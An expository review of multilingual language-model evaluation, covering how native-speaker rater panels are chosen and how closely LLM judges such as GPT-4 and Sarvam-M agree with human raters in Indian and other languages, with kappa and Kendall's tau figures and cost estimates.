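Evaluators have to decide who counts as local, and their rules are often loose. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether model judges notice cultural mistakes, used 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They had to have spent at least half their lives in the country and to know English well. Most were recruited through universities or Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Under the residence rule, a 40-year-old who left Dhaka at 20 qualifies, even though the mobile payment service bKash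 didn't exist when she left. The English requirement and the recruitment channels favour well-educated people.

Where evaluators recruit raters also affects whose judgments they collect. Karya, which focuses on rural areas, will reach different native speakers than a university mailing list, and open sites such as Arena get whoever decides to vote. Speakers of one language can also differ in country and dialect, so a Bengali speaker from Dhaka may be the wrong judge for Kolkata.

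Kirk and colleagues tested how well a narrow panel chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American part of PRISM, selected the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other Americans. All-male panels tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. All-White panels did slightly better than mixed ones for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't White. Very small panels also did worse than larger ones.

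No panel could have pleased most people. When participants saw the most popular model in the American sample next to three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

A developer can partly address this by matching the panel to the product's expected users, as YouGov matched its samples to each country's adults. That costs more than asking for native speakers, and an online panel in India will still miss people who are rarely online. But if a chatbot is for farmers in Karnataka, fifty of those farmers are probably more useful than a sample of all Indian adults.

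### Crossing the raters with the prompts

Local raters should matter most for local prompts, which depend on local facts more often than translated prompts do. Testing this requires local and outside raters to judge the same models' answers to both kinds of prompt.

No such study seems to exist. PRISM comes closest for rankings, but its participants rated replies to their own questions. The larger dataset Zhang and colleagues collected after their survey includes both prewritten prompts and prompts the annotators wrote, but nobody outside an annotator's country judged the answers to that annotator's own prompts. The project also wasn't designed to rank models.

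The closest design is in *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), which took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and machine-translated each summary into the other 13 languages. People in all 14 countries read the summaries in their own language and wrote morals for them, so each group read one local story and 13 foreign ones.

Where the readers lived made little difference to what they wrote. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, morals by people from different language groups scored about 0.42. Morals by people from the same group scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.054). Readers of the same language also agreed about equally well on local and translated stories, but each language had only one local story, and three people wrote morals for it, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

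Wu and Piper then asked readers in the 14 countries to choose between pairs of morals for five of the stories, and collected more than 2,100 choices. All the morals went through the same machine translation steps, so natural wording couldn't give the local ones an advantage. Readers slightly preferred morals by people from their own country, but they cared much more about whether the moral fitted the story. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, wherever the human writers came from. GPT-4o was the only model in this part of the study, so the results don't show whether readers in Japan and Brazil would rank several models differently.

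The missing experiment could be done in any language with speakers abroad. Raters in Kolkata and Bengali speakers who have lived in London for years could compare the same two models on local prompts and on translated American ones. The main difficulty is the number of comparisons needed. With 200 independent comparisons for each of the four combinations of rater group and prompt type, the 95% interval for the extra effect of local raters on local prompts would be about 14 points either way. Cutting that to five points would take around 1,500 comparisons per combination, or 6,000 in all, though fewer might be enough because both groups would judge the same answers.

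## Language models as stand-ins for native-speaker raters

Rating answers by hand is slow. Watts and colleagues collected 91,000 human judgments for Pariksha, which took roughly 7,600 hours at about five minutes each. For Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues collected about 150,000 judgments from people and about 1.3 million from four language models. Because model judges are much cheaper, many multilingual evaluations, including SeaBench, rely on one for their rankings.

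A developer who uses a language model as a judge in place of local raters needs it to rank models as those raters would, though it doesn't have to match their judgment of every answer.

### GPT-4 and the Pariksha raters

In 2024, Watts and colleagues gave GPT-4 similar instructions to the native speakers' and had it judge all the same comparisons and individual answers. The table shows Fleiss' kappa.

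| Format | Prompts | People with one another | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | All | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise | Health and money | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Standalone | All | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Standalone | Health and money | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Standalone | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. It did much worse on standalone ratings, especially for cultural prompts.

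The rankings agreed better than these figures suggest. Averaged over the ten languages, Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.76 for pairwise comparisons (about 12% of model pairs in opposite orders) and 0.65 for standalone ratings (about 18%). In Hindi, the ranking changed less when GPT-4 replaced people (tau was 0.80 for pairwise and 0.67 for standalone) than when people switched from one format to the other (about 0.63).

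Agreement varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. On standalone ratings, tau was 0.91 in Telugu but only 0.43 in Bengali. The choice of models also raised GPT-4's agreement with the human raters, because several small models without Indian-language training were so much worse than the rest that almost any judge would have ranked them near the bottom.

### Why rankings can agree when verdicts don't

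Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 70% of prompts, and the judge does too, but its choices are statistically independent of theirs. They will agree on 58% of prompts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If each model's answer appears first half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only (0.58 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.16. Yet both put A ahead by 70 to 30, because their disagreements favour each model equally often.

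A judge can also agree closely with people yet rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer A on 52% of prompts, and the judge matches 90% of their verdicts, but every disagreement favours B. Kappa is about 0.8, which is excellent, but the judge prefers A on only 42% of prompts and so ranks B above A.

A judge's ranking of models depends less on how often it disagrees with people than on whether its disagreements favour particular models. In Marathi, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched people's unusually poorly, but the two rankings still agreed closely (tau = 0.82), so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out. Other disagreements did not cancel out, and GPT-4 ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest rise among the 11 models that Watts and colleagues checked.

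GPT-4 also picked a winner between bad answers more often than people did. When the raters had found invented facts in both answers, they still picked a winner in 53% of comparisons, while GPT-4 did so in 87%. This isn't always a mistake, since one of the answers may still be more useful. But when Watts and colleagues read some of the comparisons that people had called ties, they found that GPT-4 would choose even between two gibberish answers, and that confidently stated inventions could mislead it. A model that confidently invents facts could therefore rise in GPT-4's rankings.

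### GPT-5 in first place and last place

For Samiksha, Bhat and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and the Indian model Sarvam-M as judges. All four were also among the models being tested. The judges applied the same criteria as the native speakers but produced quite different rankings.

| Format | Who judged | First place | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | Native speakers | Qwen3-235B | 14th of 14 |
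| Standalone | Model judges | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| Pairwise | Native speakers | Gemma 3 27B | 2nd of 14 |
| Pairwise | Model judges | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

The judges and people disagreed sharply about GPT-5 only in the standalone ratings. In Hindi, for example, the judges ranked it first and people ranked it eighth.

Bhat and colleagues report an overall tau of 0.27 between people and the judges but don't specify the format. If it compares the standalone rankings of the 14 models that people rated, people and the judges order about 33 of the 91 pairs differently. GPT-5 accounts for 13 of these, because people rank it last and the judges rank it first. Without GPT-5, tau would be about 0.49, and about a quarter of the remaining pairs would still be reversed. For instance, people put all four Qwen models in the top five, while the judges put them 2nd, 7th, 8th and 10th.

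Self-preference can't explain GPT-5's high rank, since none of the judge models came from OpenAI. A preference for long answers is also an unlikely explanation, because the judges scored shorter answers higher on average. They may have given higher scores for the abstract, technical style that lowered GPT-5's ratings from people, though nobody has tested this by rewriting its answers.

The judges were least informative on trust and local knowledge, two criteria that matter a great deal in a local evaluation. On trust, they usually chose "only after checking", averaging 2.04 out of 3. On local knowledge, they gave their highest average, 2.72, although human raters found larger differences between models on this criterion than on any other. Bhat and colleagues accept that a model given only a question and an answer can't be expected to judge local relevance properly. They don't report whether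 the judges detected the Bengali answers that recommended Bangladeshi payment services.

The team then added human-rated examples to the instructions of two of the judges, to try to bring their judgments closer to people's. Each example came from the same language and subject as the answer under review, and two native speakers had agreed fully on it. Sarvam-M's tau with the human ranking rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking. Qwen3-235B, which already agreed with people more, improved only a little.

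The published significance levels are consistent with a rise in Sarvam-M's tau from about 0.27 to about 0.49, which would still leave roughly a quarter of the model pairs in the wrong order. The examples also taught the judge to imitate people's standalone ratings. People ranked GPT-5 second in pairwise comparisons, so the judge moved further from that ranking when it dropped GPT-5 from first to sixth.

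### Forty-two judges

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges are right when several of them agree. They used answers from Pariksha and from Samiksha's pilot on health questions. Their 42 judges were 15 existing models and 27 versions that they had trained or given examples.

Only five of the judges rated the Pariksha answers: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. But those answers provide the clearest test, because three native speakers had rated each one separately. The team measured agreement on 1,182 answers in eight languages using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

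| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

The judges agreed with one another on language quality as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. If they had been rating the same qualities as people, with a similar amount of random error, the correlations among judges, among people, and between judges and people would all have been about 0.36. The judges must have shared some standard for good Hindi or Bengali that native speakers didn't.

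The judges agreed much more closely with people on task quality, which covers whether an answer did what the prompt asked. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this is because task quality is easier to verify, which is plausible. But it is only one criterion, and the answers came from models from 2024 or earlier. Some of those models produced gibberish, which is easy to mark down, so agreement might be lower on answers from current models.

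These results depend on whether the judges are compared with one person or with an average of several. The average of three people's scores contains less random error than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. On task quality, the judges' correlation with that average was 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people, but their correlation with one person at a time was only 0.418. Watts and colleagues seem to have compared GPT-4 with the raters' combined verdict, so their kappa of 0.49 may be inflated for the same reason.

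The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and only 0.005 in Telugu. GPT-4's standalone ranking in Pariksha had likewise matched people's ranking worst in Bengali and best in Telugu, but both analyses use the same human ratings, so neither independently confirms the other.

The reanalysis provides no new evidence about pairwise comparison in Pariksha. In the released data, GPT-4's pairwise choices tended to be the opposite of people's, and the team excluded them because it suspected that someone had swapped the labels for the two answers.

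Agreement between model judges and people was lower still on the health pilot, where kappa in pairwise comparisons was 0.128, compared with 0.445 between judges. The pilot's published ratings don't identify individual raters, so nobody can tell how much of this low agreement comes from people disagreeing with one another. Even so, Hamna and colleagues found that people and two model judges broadly agreed on the order of the three models in the standalone ratings. In pairwise comparisons, however, GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M to Qwen3, while people and Sarvam-M, when it was the judge, preferred Qwen3.

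### Why adding judges stops helping

Each judge's error has two parts, one that it shares with the other judges and one of its own. If the parts are independent, averaging the scores of n judges gives

variance of the error = shared part + (individual part / n)

Suppose the shared part of the error variance is 1 and the individual part is 4. The error variance is then 5 for one judge, 1.8 for the average of five, and 1.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding judges can never bring it below 1, because they all share that part of the error.

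Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by comparing panels of judges, and a third native speaker, with the average of two other native speakers. The paper reports the results as angles, which the table converts to correlations. The last column estimates what five native speakers would achieve if they agreed with one another as much as the original three did.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One native speaker | Five native speakers (estimate) |
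|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Invented facts | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Going from one model judge to five helped a good deal, but the gains shrank quickly. The team estimates that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40 on language quality, slightly below one native speaker, though this estimate extrapolates from five judges. The gap between five judges and five native speakers is much larger, because the native speakers' errors cancel out more fully.

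On task quality, two model judges together did slightly better than one native speaker, so a small panel of models could replace a single human rater for that criterion. Models with very different training might share fewer errors, but using models from several companies does not guarantee this, since the most similar pairs of judges in the health pilot came from different companies.

### What training changed

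The team also trained Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse 32B to judge the health answers as people did. Some versions learned from about 5,700 human ratings, some from about 2,900 human choices between two answers, and some from both.

Before training, the judges gave most answers similar marks, and their scores varied only about a third as much as people's. After training, their scores varied slightly more than people's, but the average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. The judges had begun to use the whole scale, but they often gave high or low marks to the wrong answers. Training also made the scores for completeness less accurate.

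Mukherjee and colleagues split each change in a language-model judge's scores into three parts: one that exaggerated its original scores, one that moved towards people's scores, and the rest. The part that moved towards people's scores was never more than 3.5% of the change.

Putting up to three human-rated examples in the instructions, without any training, helped some judges much more than others. Sarvam-M's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.106 to 0.184, while its best version trained without such examples reached 0.136. Using both training and examples did not raise it above 0.184. Gemma did about equally well with examples (0.166) and with training (0.164). Examples hardly improved Aya Expanse (0.011 to 0.019), but training raised it to 0.107. Even 0.184 is low, but small improvements on single answers can add up over thousands of questions. This may be why examples clearly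 improved Sarvam-M's ranking of models in the full Samiksha study.

### Indian languages in Latin letters

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, writing "aap kaise hain" for "how are you?" in Hindi. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models translate 142 English questions and answers into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written this way. One native speaker per language then scored 24 of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 provided scores for comparison.

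On average, Claude's scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12. Claude gave one Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 10.4 points, while the native speaker gave it 3. The native speakers often found Gemini's wording too formal for the conversation. Gemini also switched to native script in 17% of its Telugu answers and once inserted a Russian word.

The 72 answers overstate how often a judge would go wrong, because the researchers chose many of them for suspected failures. Each language had only one reader, so the study can't show how far two native speakers would have differed. All the material came from English, so the study tests something close to translation rather than answers to questions that Indians had asked.

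The paper mainly studied automatic scores that measure how close an answer's meaning is to the English original. One such score ranked the four models in the same order as the native speakers did. But it gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost identical scores, 0.790 and 0.786, while the native speakers gave them 10.7 and 9.3 points. It also gave full marks to answers that had copied the English. The paper doesn't report how the scores Claude gave would have ranked the models, so it shows that Claude made large errors on single answers but not whether those errors would have changed the order.

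### When to use a model judge

A model judge is good enough to narrow a long list of models to a shortlist. GPT-4 could do this in most of Pariksha's languages, and in Samiksha's pairwise comparisons both people and model judges ranked Aya Expanse last. The shortlist should be generous, though, because a standalone evaluation by Samiksha's model judges would have dropped some of the Qwen models that people liked best. Model judges can also reasonably check whether an answer followed the prompt, but for some faults, such as Telugu characters in an answer that should be in Latin letters, a few lines of code are cheaper and more reliable.

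Native speakers are still needed to choose between the last few candidates and to judge whether the language sounds natural or the advice fits the place. Bhat and colleagues recommend using people to assess overall quality and models to find particular kinds of error. This seems to trust the models too much, because in Pariksha GPT-4 missed many invented facts and grammar mistakes, which are the kinds of error a judge should find.

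Model judges are especially risky for comparing translated and local prompts. In Pariksha's standalone ratings, GPT-4 agreed with people less on cultural prompts than on prompts about health and money. If a judge favours different models when it doesn't know the local facts, the ranking can change between translated and local prompts even if people would rank the models the same way on both. The judge could also hide a change that people would have noticed. SEA-LION's rise on SeaBench is based on GPT-4o's scores, so human raters might not have ranked it any higher.

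A developer can test a judge before relying on it. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend having at least three native speakers rate the same answers, then checking whether the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. The test takes several hundred answers. When the team used only half of its 405 health answers, it could no longer reliably tell which judges did better than chance. At the pilot's rate of 20 rupees per rating, three ratings for each of 400 answers would cost 24,000 rupees, or about $270, plus recruitment and training. The developer would need to repeat the test in each language, because a judge that does well in Telugu may do badly in Bengali.
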